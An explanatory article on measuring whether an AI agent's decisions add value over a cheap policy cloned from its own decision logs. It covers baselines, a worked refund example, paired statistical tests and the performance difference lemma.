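# Measuring an AI agent's value added over a simple policy fitted to its own past behavior

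## The question and a worked example

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal with some autonomy by repeatedly observing its situation and choosing an action. The OECD web page *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition and adds that agents use tools and adapt to changing inputs. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to write text, including commands to other software. Companies use them for repetitive work, such as answering support requests or sorting failed software tests. Such an agent makes thousands of decisions, usually with a paid model call for each, and leaves a record of them all.

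An engineer can use that record to build an imitation of the agent that is cheap to run. An evaluator then tests both on cases that neither has seen. If the imitation does as well as the agent, the agent's deliberation has added nothing measurable on those cases, however thoughtful its written reasoning looks. If the agent does better, the evaluator can measure the gap and weigh it against the agent's cost.

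### Policies, logs and clones

A policy is any rule that maps what is observed to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. "Refer every refund above $200 to a human" is a policy. So is an LLM together with its prompt and tools. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) has a compact notation for the second kind. An agent with task *x* has so far taken actions *a* and received observations *o*, which together form its history τ. It then draws its next action from its policy π:

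$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t), \qquad \tau_t = ((a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_t,o_t))$$

The tilde means "drawn from". The agent has a probability for each action, so it can choose different actions when given the same history twice. Even a perfect imitation would therefore sometimes choose a different action than the agent does.

The decision log is the record of what the agent saw, what it chose and, where known, what followed. An LLM hardly ever writes the same message twice, but its decisions repeat far more than its words do, so a simple policy fitted to the log may still be able to imitate it. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) studied agents that help simulated telephone customers with faulty phones. They ran 1,721 conversations through a program that kept only the few facts on which a good next move depends, such as the kind of problem and whether it was fixed yet.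 The agents had written 18,254 different messages, but the conversations passed through only 69 distinct states, and the last 179 conversations added no new ones. A similar reduction worked less well for an agent whose work consists mostly of writing. For an agent that repairs code in SymPy, a mathematics library, the state determined the next action on only 15 to 22% of turns.

Fitting a policy to logged choices goes by the name of behavior cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats it as ordinary supervised learning: the situation is the input, the logged action is the label, and no model of reward comes into it. In the form that *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) uses, the engineer picks a family of policies *f* with adjustable parameters θ and looks for the setting under which the logged actions were most probable:

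$$\max_\theta \; \sum_i \log f_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here *s* is a logged situation and *a* is the action the agent took in it. For an agent that handles refunds, the log might hold one row per request, with columns for the amount, the days since purchase, the customer's earlier refunds and the agent's choice. The engineer fits a small decision tree that predicts the agent's choice from the other columns, freezes it, and runs it on next month's requests. This tree is a clone, a simple policy fitted to reproduce the agent's choices as well as it can, without any data on how those choices turned out. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds on gift cards, a good clone will also refuse them.

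In policy distillation, a "student" policy learns from a "teacher". Behavior cloning is the special case in which the student has only the teacher's logged situations and actions. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in other cases the student may also have access to the teacher's probabilities or to rewards.

The question is whether the agent does better on new cases than its clone, a simple policy fitted to the agent's past behavior. The agent's value added is its result minus the clone's result on the same new cases, before or after subtracting the cost of running each. Psychologists have asked this question about human judges. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a linear formula to each of 29 clinicians' own judgments, and 86% of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians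 they were fitted to. Economists have asked a similar question about fund managers. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, could predict the direction of managers' trades 71% of the time from their past behavior.

### What other baselines leave open

Evaluators already compare agents with many things, and a clone may seem like one baseline too many. The usual ones answer different questions.

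Chance is the weakest of these baselines. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) reports results for three players without an LLM against LLM opponents in ten strategy board games, and the one that picked legal moves at random scored 0.8%. An agent that beats chance is doing something systematic, but a simple rule that needs no language model, such as approving every refund under $50 and referring the rest, might beat chance comfortably too.

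A comparison with another model sets one deliberating system against a second. Even what it compares can be unclear, since, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out, some benchmarks compare models inside the same surrounding software and others compare complete systems. Suppose the evaluator has sorted that out. A large lead over another model can still go with a small lead over something very simple. On one set of 114 telephone-support tasks, Vatsa and Eiers found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111 and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, solved 31. That is a gap of 80 tasks. A controller that made no model calls at all solved 90, which cuts Opus's lead to 21. (The controller was not a clone. An algorithm worked out its moves from the frequency of each fault and the cost of checking for it.)

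Human baselines compare the agent with a standard people care about. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This helps a company choose between an agent and a person. It helps less once the agent has been working for a year, because a clone of the agent reproduces most of its choices and may well beat the average adult too.

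A fixed rule written by hand comes closest to a clone, and a model may do no better than the rule. Vatsa and Eiers also studied failed software tests at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where each failure is either a real fault or a temporary glitch. The rule "rerun the test once, then escalate to a person" cost $13.23 per failure, counting machine time and developers' time. Qwen3.8-27B, with the relevant prices and probabilities in its prompt, also cost $13.23 per failure.

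Such a result depends on who wrote the rule. In the board games, a player with fixed scores for each type of action reached 10.0%, while one that used those scores to search ahead through simulated play reached 44.6%. Neither used an LLM, so "better than a conventional program" could refer to very different levels of play. Over many cases, an agent may also have settled on a good rule that no human thought to write down. If we compare the agent only with a handwritten rule, we attribute the whole gain to its deliberation, even if it now applies its own rule mechanically. A clone can learn that rule from the log. The baseline then comes from the agent's own record, though the evaluator still has to choose what the clone sees and how complex it may be.

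### A thousand refunds

A shop uses an AI agent that either approves each refund request or refers it to a member of staff. The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer fits a simple policy, called the clone, to the agent's past decisions. The agent and the clone then each decide the same 1,000 new requests, and an auditor later establishes the correct decision for each one.

The agent and the clone choose the same action on 900 requests, so the agreement rate is 90%. On each of these requests they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in their number of correct decisions comes from the other 100. With only two possible actions, exactly one policy is right each time they differ. The agent is right 60 times and the clone 40 times, so the agent adds 20 correct decisions.

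Suppose each correct decision is worth $5 to the shop. The agent's gross value added is then $100. The agent costs $0.30 per decision and the clone costs $0.001, so the whole batch costs $300 with the agent and $1 with the clone. Subtracting the $299 difference from the agent's gross value added gives a net value added of −$199. On these figures, the shop should run the clone.

These prices are plausible. Vatsa and Eiers paid $0.43 to $0.49 for each support conversation that Opus handled alone, though a conversation contains many decisions. *AutoHarness* (2026) describes policies written entirely as program code for 16 text games. Running them cost almost nothing, while the runs with two settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

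For decisions with two options, the arithmetic fits in one line. Let *N* be the number of new cases, α the agreement rate, *p* the share of disagreements in which the agent is right, *v* the value of a correct decision, and *c* the cost per decision of the agent (A) or the clone (C):

$$\text{net value added} = N(1-\alpha)(2p-1)\,v \;-\; N(c_A - c_C)$$

The first term is the gross value added. The factor 2*p* − 1 is there because each disagreement counts as plus one when the agent is right and minus one when the clone is. (With three or more options both can be wrong, and the evaluator has to count correct decisions directly.) Changing the two inputs that describe behavior, with all prices fixed, gives results like these:

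| Agreement rate | Agent right when they differ | Gross value added | Net value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 of 100 | $100 | −$199 |
| 90% | 90 of 100 | $400 | $101 |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | −$100 | −$399 |
| 98% | 20 of 20 | $100 | −$199 |
| 60% | 200 of 400 | $0 | −$299 |

The first three agents have the same agreement rate but very different values. An agent that departs from its clone on a tenth of cases may be correcting the clone's mistakes or replacing its right answers with wrong ones. The fourth agent almost never departs from its clone, but it adds as much value as the first because it is right every time it does. The last agent departs most often and adds no value. The agreement rate does limit how much value an agent can add. At 90% agreement on 1,000 cases, the agent can be ahead by at most 100 correct decisions, or $500.

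Net value added can also change when the agent's behavior does not. In the original example, the agent would break even if a correct decision were worth $14.95 instead of $5, or if the agent's price fell to about $0.10 a decision. A furniture shop and a phone case shop could run the same agent, see the same 20 extra correct decisions, and rightly make opposite choices about whether to use it. Reporting only the net figure as a finding about the agent is therefore a mistake, because the figure also depends on the agent's price and the value of a correct decision.

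### The same three answers in a running system

*TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running this experiment on part of a real agent. The agent does everyday digital tasks in simulated apps, and at each step GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, narrows a long catalog of software tools to a shortlist. Levy and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 in that step with a small classifier, a set of decision trees that takes about 45 seconds to train on an ordinary processor. Because they trained it only on the agent's own successful runs, it is an outcome-filtered copy of the agent's shortlisting rather than a strict clone.

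The copy appears to agree very well with the agent, at least by a lenient measure. Across five apps, its nine top-ranked tools included 92 to 100% of the tools that the agent's successful runs had used. When Levy and colleagues cut the list to the exact number of tools each task required, the figure fell to between 61 and 96%, so any quoted agreement figure needs a definition of agreement.

To measure value, they tested the running agent on 24 new tasks, both with GPT-5.4 making the shortlist and with the classifier making it. The agent completed 29.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 27.1% with the classifier. The gross value added of the GPT-5.4 call is therefore 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to +19, which is too wide to tell whether the expensive call helps at all.

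The costs are much less uncertain. Each GPT-5.4 shortlist costs $0.052, and each classifier shortlist costs $0.0000002. If the 2.1-point difference were real and each task needed only one shortlist, a completed task would have to be worth about $2.50 to cover the cost of the GPT-5.4 call. Tasks with several steps need several shortlists, which raises this break-even value in proportion.

Work on distillation gives another reason to distinguish agreement from value. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) trained small language models (students) on the output of larger ones (teachers), then measured each student's accuracy and how often its answers matched its teacher's. On mathematical reasoning, they found no statistically significant correlation between the two. The students were language models with abilities of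 their own, so they could answer correctly where their teachers did not. A small decision tree would do so less often.

An imitation that performs well may still not be cheap to run. Vatsa and Eiers trained Qwen3.8-27B on 229 support conversations that Opus had completed successfully. On 114 new tasks, this copy solved 100, compared with 110 for Opus and 31 for Qwen without the training. Opus's gross value added was therefore 10 tasks over the copy, compared with 79 over the untrained model. But the copy called its model 17.6 times per conversation, slightly more often than Opus did, so any saving had to come from a lower price per call.

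## Which imitation to compare the agent with

An agent's value added depends on which imitation it is compared with. Almost any agent will beat a policy that does the same thing every time, but almost none will clearly beat a copy that is as large as the agent and needs as much compute. Imitations between these extremes differ in how much information about the situation they use, and a tie with each one means something different.

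### Policies that ignore the situation

The simplest imitation always takes the agent's most frequent past action. If a refund agent has approved 80% of requests, this policy approves every request and agrees with the agent about 80% of the time. Any reported agreement rate therefore needs this baseline for comparison. For the fund managers in Cohen, Lu and Nguyen's study, always guessing the most frequent action would have been right about 52% of the time, compared with 71% for the fitted model.

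If the agent's results are no better than this policy's, its departures from its usual choice have gained nothing. Levy and colleagues tried a similar policy on three kinds of decision, one of which was choosing among 14 agent systems to handle each task. Using the same system every time scored 36%, while letting GPT-5.4 choose scored 23%. A fixed choice also scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the other two kinds of decision. (It was the choice with the best overall results, not the most frequent one, so it had some benefit of hindsight.)

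The placebo policy draws actions at random in the proportions in which the agent chose them in the past. For the refund agent, it approves each request with probability 0.8 and refers the rest to staff, whatever the request. If $p_k$ is the share of action *k* in the agent's log, the expected agreement rates are:

$$\text{most frequent action: } \max_k p_k \qquad\qquad \text{placebo: } \sum_k p_k^2$$

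Here that gives 80% and 68%. The placebo can never agree with the agent more often than the most frequent action does, but it takes rare actions as often as the agent. This matters because referring requests to staff takes up their time and catches some fraud, even if the requests are chosen at random. The agent could therefore beat a policy that approves everything merely by referring some requests, but it can beat the placebo, which refers just as many, only by referring the right ones.

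### A placebo test of an AI adviser

*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) reports a test of this kind on an agent's adviser. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5.5, working through a Linux command line on tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. The adviser was Jev 1.13, a decision model. Such models return probabilities over a fixed set of options in a single pass, without writing out reasoning (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *System1-Arena*).

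The program around the agent consulted Jev after two failed commands in a row, after a repeated command or output, at every tenth step, and whenever the agent asked to finish. When the agent asked to finish, Jev could accept the request or tell the agent to verify its work first. In the other cases, Jev could let the agent continue, tell it to investigate or try another approach, or abandon the task.

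Vats tested whether Jev's advice would make the agent cheaper without making it worse, and specified the comparison before running it. The five arms were no adviser, a set of written rules, a small LLM (Claude Haiku 5.5), Jev, and a placebo. The placebo picked its advice at random, matching the frequencies of Jev's choices on eight other tasks. For example, when the agent asked to finish, the placebo accepted with probability 65.2% and asked for verification with probability 34.8%, no matter what the agent had done. Each arm made three attempts at each of 21 held-out tasks, for 315 trials in total.

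| Adviser | Attempts passed | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Requests to verify per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 63 | 73.0% | $0.177 | – |
| Written rules | 46 of 63 | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48 of 63 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |
| Jev | 46 of 63 | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 45 of 63 | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |

Jev's advice led to one more pass than random advice did. The difference in pass rates, 73.0% against 71.4%, has a 95% interval from −4.8 to +9.5 percentage points. The difference in cost is clearer. On a typical task the agent cost 1.22 times as much with Jev as with the placebo, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.39. (This ratio is a geometric mean over tasks, so it differs from the ratio of the average costs in the table.)

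The study also has a most-frequent-action baseline, its no-adviser arm, although Vats does not describe it as one. Jev's most frequent choices on the eight preparatory tasks were "continue" and "finish", neither of which changes a run, so a policy that always made those choices would be the same as having no adviser. Runs with Jev had the same pass rate as runs in that arm and cost 19% more.

Jev's judgments did contain information about which attempts would pass. Vats replayed 53 requests to finish, taken from the arm without an adviser, and compared Jev's probability of "finish" with whether the attempt passed. The chance that a randomly chosen passing attempt received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failing one (the AUROC) was 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. The written rules scored 0.62 and Haiku 0.60. Only seven of the 53 attempts failed, so the 0.78 is a rough figure.

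This ranking did not lead to useful actions because Jev's estimates were far too pessimistic. It gave "finish" an average probability of 50%, but 87% of the attempts passed. It would have triggered verification 29 times, including 23 when the work was already correct. Jev also never selected "abandon", the only option designed to save money. Of the 17 attempts that failed without an adviser, 10 ran until they hit a time or spending limit.

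The placebo's frequencies came from just 31 decisions, 23 about finishing and 8 about progress, and on the new tasks Jev asked for verification about 1.5 times as often as the placebo did. Jev's extra cost may therefore come partly from how often it intervened and partly from when, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

The tasks also left little room for advice to change the pass rate. In earlier trial runs, the agent had passed 14 of the 21 tasks twice and failed another four twice, so only three were of middling difficulty. The cost result has broader support, since Jev's arm was more expensive than the arm without an adviser on 15 of the 21 tasks.

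Other informative signals have beaten a random control. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a small open model used its own word probabilities to score how likely each of an agent's actions was to be correct. Where mistakes gave no visible sign, agents given these scores succeeded 7.8 percentage points more often than agents given random scores. Those agents could decide how to respond to a low score, whereas Jev's probabilities reached the agent only as a fixed message.

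### Policies that respond to the situation

Repeating the last action requires no fitting at all. It is a serious rival wherever situations change slowly, as they do for an agent that decides each day whether to keep an investment. If the agent cannot beat it, then changing course has gained nothing, and most of the daily deliberation could stop. (A fitted clone can also learn this rule by accident.)

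Language models tend to repeat themselves in some settings. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors and searched for short programs that predicted the models' moves. The programs for Google's Gemini 2.5 models and for GPT OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, included a tendency to repeat the previous move.

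An agent working through a task step by step may rarely repeat an action, but its last action can still help predict its next one. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) recorded 6,014 tool calls by an LLM agent in simulated science experiments and measured the uncertainty about which tool came next. The uncertainty was 3.50 bits based only on how often the agent used each tool, equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tools. It fell to 2.52 bits (about 6 tools) given the last tool, and to 1.93 bits (about 4) given the last two. For instance, the agent followed 88.7% of its moves to a new place by looking around.

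The second drop is less certain than the first because a table of what follows each pair of tools has thousands of entries, and 6,014 calls are too few to fill them reliably. Still, if such a table performs as well as an agent, the agent has been following a routine in which each step triggers the next. Jia and Li used a similar table, adjusted for how relevant and successful each tool was, to skip the LLM whenever one tool stood out. This cut inference costs by up to 30% while the agent made similar progress on its tasks.

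A linear model or a small decision tree uses a few facts about the present case. Sometimes one adjustable number is enough to predict an agent well. In a game that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, studied, two LLM agents at a time each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. A rule called fictitious play assumes that an agent favors the letters its recent partners chose. If *b(i)* is the share of remembered partners who chose letter *i*, the rule's expected payoff *U(i)* and predicted probability *P(i)* are:

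$$U(i) = 100\,b(i) - 50\,(1-b(i)), \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{U(i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{U(j)/\tau}}$$

The only fitted number is τ, which sets how random the choice is. This rule predicted the agents' choices far better than chance, even while the group was still using many different letters. A different rule, which favors the letter that has brought the agent the best rewards so far, was right about as often for most of the game, though its probabilities fit less well. A simple rule can therefore reproduce an agent's behavior well even if the agent doesn't follow that rule.

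*TRACER* (Rida, 2026) cloned Claude Sonnet 4.6 at realistic scale on the task of sorting messages by what the customer wants. The clone converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then chose a category using a conventional classifier fitted to Sonnet's logged answers. With 77 banking categories, the clone agreed with Sonnet on 89.4% of 3,080 new messages. The clone was right on 80.4% of them and Sonnet on 81.0%. On a second set, with 150 categories, the clone was right 92.4% of the time and Sonnet 93.1%.

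Sonnet's gross value added was therefore below one percentage point on both sets. Sonnet had made up seven categories that were not on its list, and the clone learned to use those too.

The same method failed at telling whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Even with 10,000 examples and the correct answers as labels, no classifier reached 85% agreement. Rida suggests that the embedding did not represent the logical relation between the two sentences. So when a small model does worse than the agent, the agent may be reasoning, or the model's features may leave out information that another simple policy could have used.

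The features can matter far more than the type of model. Levy and colleagues tested classifiers ranging from decision trees to neural networks on choosing skills for an agent. All of them did comparably well with features describing the agent's state and past behavior, but scored between about 10 and 21% with only the text of the task and of each skill.

A sequence model, such as a recurrent neural network, reads the whole history in order and forms its own features. If it ties with the agent where a tree did not, the agent was probably using its history in a regular way that the tree's columns did not capture. But a more flexible model can be a worse imitation. Wang and colleagues had 90,000 moves from each LLM, yet their recurrent network predicted GPT 5.1 and both Gemini 2.5 models less well than the short programs did, which they attribute to overfitting.

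A small distilled network is often a small language model trained on the agent's log. It can read free text, which a tree cannot do directly, but it also has abilities it did not learn from the log, so a tie is harder to interpret. The evaluator should therefore also test the same network without that training. Vatsa and Eiers did this with their copy of Opus and found that most of its success came from the log. An off-the-shelf small model is a poor substitute for a clone. Chen and colleagues found that small decision models rarely succeeded when they had to act repeatedly and deal with the consequences.

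A program can express any of these policies, and a person can often read it. One program by Wang and colleagues imitates Gemini 2.5 Pro by tracking which move an opponent tends to play after each of its previous moves. Their program for human players tracks only how often the opponent plays each move. Such a program is an explicit hypothesis about what the agent does, and the evaluator can test it on new opponents.

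Programs can also work with little data. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) reports that programs written by a small coding model correctly predicted 54% of LLM agents' next actions in *Partnr*, a simulated household. Language models that predicted the actions directly were right at most 33% of the time.

If code closely matches an LLM's decisions, calling the LLM may be unnecessary. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes a system that played economic games mostly through code but consulted an LLM on some decisions. In 185 logged decisions by the buyer in a persuasion game, the LLM agreed with the code 184 times, so it could have improved at most one decision. Later versions left those decisions to the code.

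### Fixing "simple" before the test

An evaluator who picks the clone after seeing the results can get almost any answer, because there are so many candidates. A weak clone makes the agent look better than it is, and the best of fifty clones may match the agent by luck. The evaluator should therefore write down in advance what the clone may use as input, how large it may be and how much it may cost to run.

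The imitation's size is the easiest choice to settle. Levy and colleagues used 300 decision trees, each at most six levels deep, for every decision. For programs, Wang and colleagues measured complexity with a formula that counts the operators and operands in the code, then took the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best one. This rule leaves no room for personal preference, but they applied it to scores on their evaluation games, so anyone who copies it should test the chosen program on a further set of new cases.

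If several candidates are within the limits, the engineer should choose the one that agrees most with the agent. Rida chose among six types of classifier in this way. Choosing the candidate with the best results instead would let outcomes indirectly influence the clone.

The cost limit needs to be a number, because imitations that are cheaper than the agent can still differ greatly in cost. A fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters reproduced the tool choices of Levy and colleagues' agent better than their trees did in four of five apps. It cost between a hundred and ten thousand times as much per call as the trees, but was still much cheaper than GPT-5.4. Whether GPT-5.4 adds value over a cheap imitation could therefore depend on which of the two it is compared with.

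The clone's inputs need the most care. It should see only what was available to the agent at the time of the decision. Suppose the refund log has a column for disputed payments, which the shop fills in a month later. A clone with that column might beat any agent, but the gap would measure the value of hindsight. Levy and colleagues excluded everything written after the decision and ran automatic tests for leaks. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave their rules the same past games that the agent had in memory.

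The agent's written reasoning is a less obvious source of leakage. Levy and colleagues' classifier could use the agent's latest thoughts, which made sense because it replaced only one step of an agent that kept running. A clone of the whole agent cannot use the agent's thoughts about the current case, because the agent would have to run to produce them.

An evaluator may give the clone less information than the agent had, and usually has to. The agent's lead over the clone may then come from the extra information rather than from skill in using it.

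### Copies trained only on successes

Unlike a clone, an outcome-filtered copy learns only from the decisions that turned out well. In the formula for behavior cloning, this adds a weight *w* that is 1 if the decision or its episode succeeded and 0 if it did not:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_i w_i \log f_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The filter changes what the comparison can show. If the refund agent wrongly refuses every gift card refund, the filter deletes those refusals, so the copy has no gift cards in its data and treats them like other purchases. The copy may well beat the agent, even if the agent's decisions are entirely predictable.

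*What Can a VLA Learn from the Agent That Calls It?* (Tao, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how well such a copy can perform in robot navigation. A robot in a simulated building receives a written instruction to find an object, such as a picture over a table in an upstairs hallway. The agent consists of a planner, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a smaller network that turns camera images and instructions into movement. The planner instructs the network, sometimes moves the robot itself, and decides when to stop. Using a method called H2E, Tao and colleagues trained the network on the agent's successful sessions and then ran it without the planner.

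On 100 new episodes, the trained network succeeded 57 times and the agent that had taught it succeeded 53 times. Before this training, the network had succeeded on 38 episodes by itself. The network used no LLM tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), while the agent used a median of 70,000 per episode. The network was also faster, with a median time of 114 seconds compared with the agent's 423.

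The gap of four episodes could be due to chance. If the two sets of results were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −10 to +18. Another version of the network, trained on 504 successful sessions instead of 63, succeeded on 53 of the same episodes, as many as the agent. The evidence that the network performs about as well as the agent and is far cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it performs better.

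The network's training also included help that a clone would not get. Tao and colleagues discarded every failed session (2,287 of 4,682 in their largest collection) and had the training procedure ignore most steps that led away from the goal. They labeled every position within a meter of the goal as a place to stop, even where the robot had kept moving. The training labels therefore depended on the distance to the goal, which the planner was never given. Forty percent of the training mix came from other sources, including expert routes computed from the building's layout.

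This help probably affected the result. An episode counts as a success if the robot stops within three meters of the goal. The agent came that close in 70 episodes and stopped there in 53, while the network came that close in 64 and stopped there in 57. The network's lead therefore came from stopping in the right place, which the distance-based labels trained it to do.

The agent's sessions still mattered a great deal. Without them, the same network trained on the expert data and distance-based labels succeeded on only 37 episodes.

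All of this is sensible if the aim is to replace the agent, but a tie with the trained network does not show that the agent was acting from habit. The training removed the agent's failures and many of its detours, and added knowledge the agent never had. The network also uses only its last 16 observations, without the planner's map or memory of the whole episode, so it may reach the same goals by different decisions. Tao and colleagues compared success rates and did not measure how often the network and the agent chose the same action. To test for habit, an evaluator needs a clone that also reproduces the agent's wrong turns.

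### Programs tuned on results

It is also possible to get a cheap policy from an LLM without any log of its decisions. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, had an LLM write a program for a task, run it, study the results and revise it, up to a fixed number of attempts. Their system kept a revision only if it raised the average score on practice runs. The finished program then ran without any model calls. What the procedure maximizes is the expected score of the program *f*:

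$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(f)]$$

This formula contains no logged actions. The LLM supplies knowledge about the task, and what stays in the program depends on the results.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated body walk, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. The starting programs averaged 0.204. The best set of programs, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, averaged 0.728. PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error, reached 0.656, and the programs of five of the ten LLMs beat it. (They trained PPO only once per task, so the narrower leads could be luck.)

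Two small decision models that chose each action from scratch scored 0.239 and 0.192. The better one took about 74 hours to run the test batch. Opus's programs finished the same batch in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, though writing and revising them had taken 23 hours.

The program does not imitate past behavior, even though the study calls the method distillation. Opus never performed these tasks move by move, so there are no choices to compare with the program's and no agent score to subtract the program's score from. A high score for the program shows that the task has a good policy that takes little compute. If an agent loses to such a program, its owner should probably use the program, but the loss alone does not show whether the agent was deliberating badly or repeating itself.

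Testing the agent against both a clone and a tuned program can help show whether its fresh decisions add value. If the agent loses to the program and only ties with its clone, it has settled into a routine that someone could improve. If it beats the clone but still loses to the program, its fresh decisions help, though less than a better rule would.

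## How to measure the difference in results

The agent's value added is a difference between two averages. Let *J*(π) be the expected result of policy π on a new case, where the result may be money, correct decisions or the share of tasks solved. For an agent *A* and its clone *C*:

$$\text{value added} = J(A) - J(C)$$

The expectation averages over possible cases and any randomness in the two policies and their surroundings, so an evaluator can only estimate it from a sample. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study the same quantity, which they call regret. They want it to be small because they are trying to imitate the agent well. Their theory does not assume that the agent is good at its job, so it applies to any agent with a log.

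### Separate decisions

A decision about one refund has no effect on the next request, so the agent and the clone face the same requests and only their disagreements count. For results of any kind, not just right or wrong decisions:

$$J(A)-J(C) = P(a_A \neq a_C)\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_A - r_C \mid a_A \neq a_C\,]$$

Here *a* is the chosen action and *r* its result. In the shop's refund example, the agent won 60 of the 100 disagreements and the clone 40. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 100 tosses can easily come out uneven. McNemar's test measures how surprising the split would be. With *b* disagreements won by the agent and *c* won by the clone:

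$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{60-40}{\sqrt{100}} = 2.0$$

The lead is two standard errors from zero. Two equally good policies would produce a lead at least this large, in either direction, about 4.6% of the time. That is just under the customary 5% limit, but two other versions of the test give 5.7%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, subtracts 1 from the lead to allow for counts being whole numbers. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a general one, uses exact coin-toss probabilities. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem for a real pair of models, with 4.9% from the approximate test and 5.4% from the exact one.

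A confidence interval for the agent's lead over the clone is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent is better, because the shop can compare the interval with the agent's extra cost. The standard error of the lead is about 10 decisions, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 40 extra correct decisions, which are worth $0 to $200 at $5 each. The agent costs $299 more to run than the clone, so it loses money anywhere in that interval. This is much stronger evidence that the agent's deliberation isn't worth the extra money than the weak evidence the shop has that it helps.

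Precision here depends on the number of disagreements. If the shop had tested 10,000 requests and the policies had still differed on only 100, split 60–40 as before, *z* would still be 2.0. With five disagreements or fewer, even an agent that wins all of them cannot pass the exact test at the 5% level. An agent that wins 20 out of 20 has the same 20-win lead as one that wins 60 out of 100, but its *z* is 4.5. For this reason, *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on what LLM agents have permission to do, calculates the smallest effect its 45 paired scenarios can detect for each possible number of disagreements.

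A test therefore needs more requests when the clone closely matches the agent. Suppose the agent is truly right in 60% of disagreements and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this. The test then needs about 194 disagreements, or about 1,900 requests if the clone agrees with the agent 90% of the time and 9,700 if it agrees 98% of the time. When two policies are almost equally good, no realistic test can separate them. *Resolution Diagnostics* includes a pair of models whose 241 disagreements split 121 to 120, and the formula for the required sample gave about 2.4 million questions.

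All this assumes both policies decide the same requests. Suppose they are both right on 810 of the other requests and both wrong on 90, so that the agent gets 870 right in total and the clone 850. If each had decided a different batch of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 15.5 instead of 10, because one batch might contain harder requests. The 20-decision lead would then be only 1.3 standard errors.

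Real refunds also differ in size, and one mistaken $2,000 refund can outweigh dozens of small ones. The evaluator should therefore add up the difference in dollars over the disagreements and compute the error bar from those amounts. If a few customers send many similar requests, the evaluator should treat each customer's requests as a group. An evaluator who tests the agent against several clones needs a stricter limit for each test. *LLMAdBench* uses a standard correction for this, called the Holm procedure.

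### Decisions that change what comes next

Most agents take a sequence of actions, so the agent and the clone soon face different situations. If a support agent asks a customer to restart a phone while its clone asks for the account number, the next situation will differ, and everything after that may too. A row-by-row comparison therefore no longer works.

A result in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), now known as the performance difference lemma, splits the total gap into contributions from single decisions. Suppose a task has three steps, and the clone succeeds 60% of the time when it takes all of them. If the agent takes the first step and the clone takes the rest, the success rate is 70%. It is still 70% if the agent takes the first two steps, and 75% if the agent takes all three. The agent's value added is then 15 percentage points,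 of which 10 come from its first decision, none from its second and 5 from its third.

Each neighboring pair in this series differs in just one decision. The agent has brought the task to that point in both, and the clone carries on afterwards in both. The lemma is the sum of these steps. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps *T*:

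$$J(A)-J(C) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t,a_t\sim A}\Big[\,Q^{C}_t(s_t,a_t) - V^{C}_t(s_t)\,\Big]$$

The situations *s* and actions *a* come from the agent's own runs of the task. *Q* is the expected result from that point on if the agent takes its action and the clone makes every later decision. *V* is the expected result if the clone makes this decision too. The gap is therefore the sum of *Q* − *V* along the agent's path, where each difference is how much better the agent's action is than the clone's, given that the clone takes over afterwards.

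As with refunds, steps where the agent and the clone choose the same action contribute nothing. But the value of each disagreement now depends on how well the clone handles the steps that follow. A clever action by the agent may add little if the clone cannot follow it up, while a dull one may add a lot if it keeps the task in situations similar to those the clone was fitted to.

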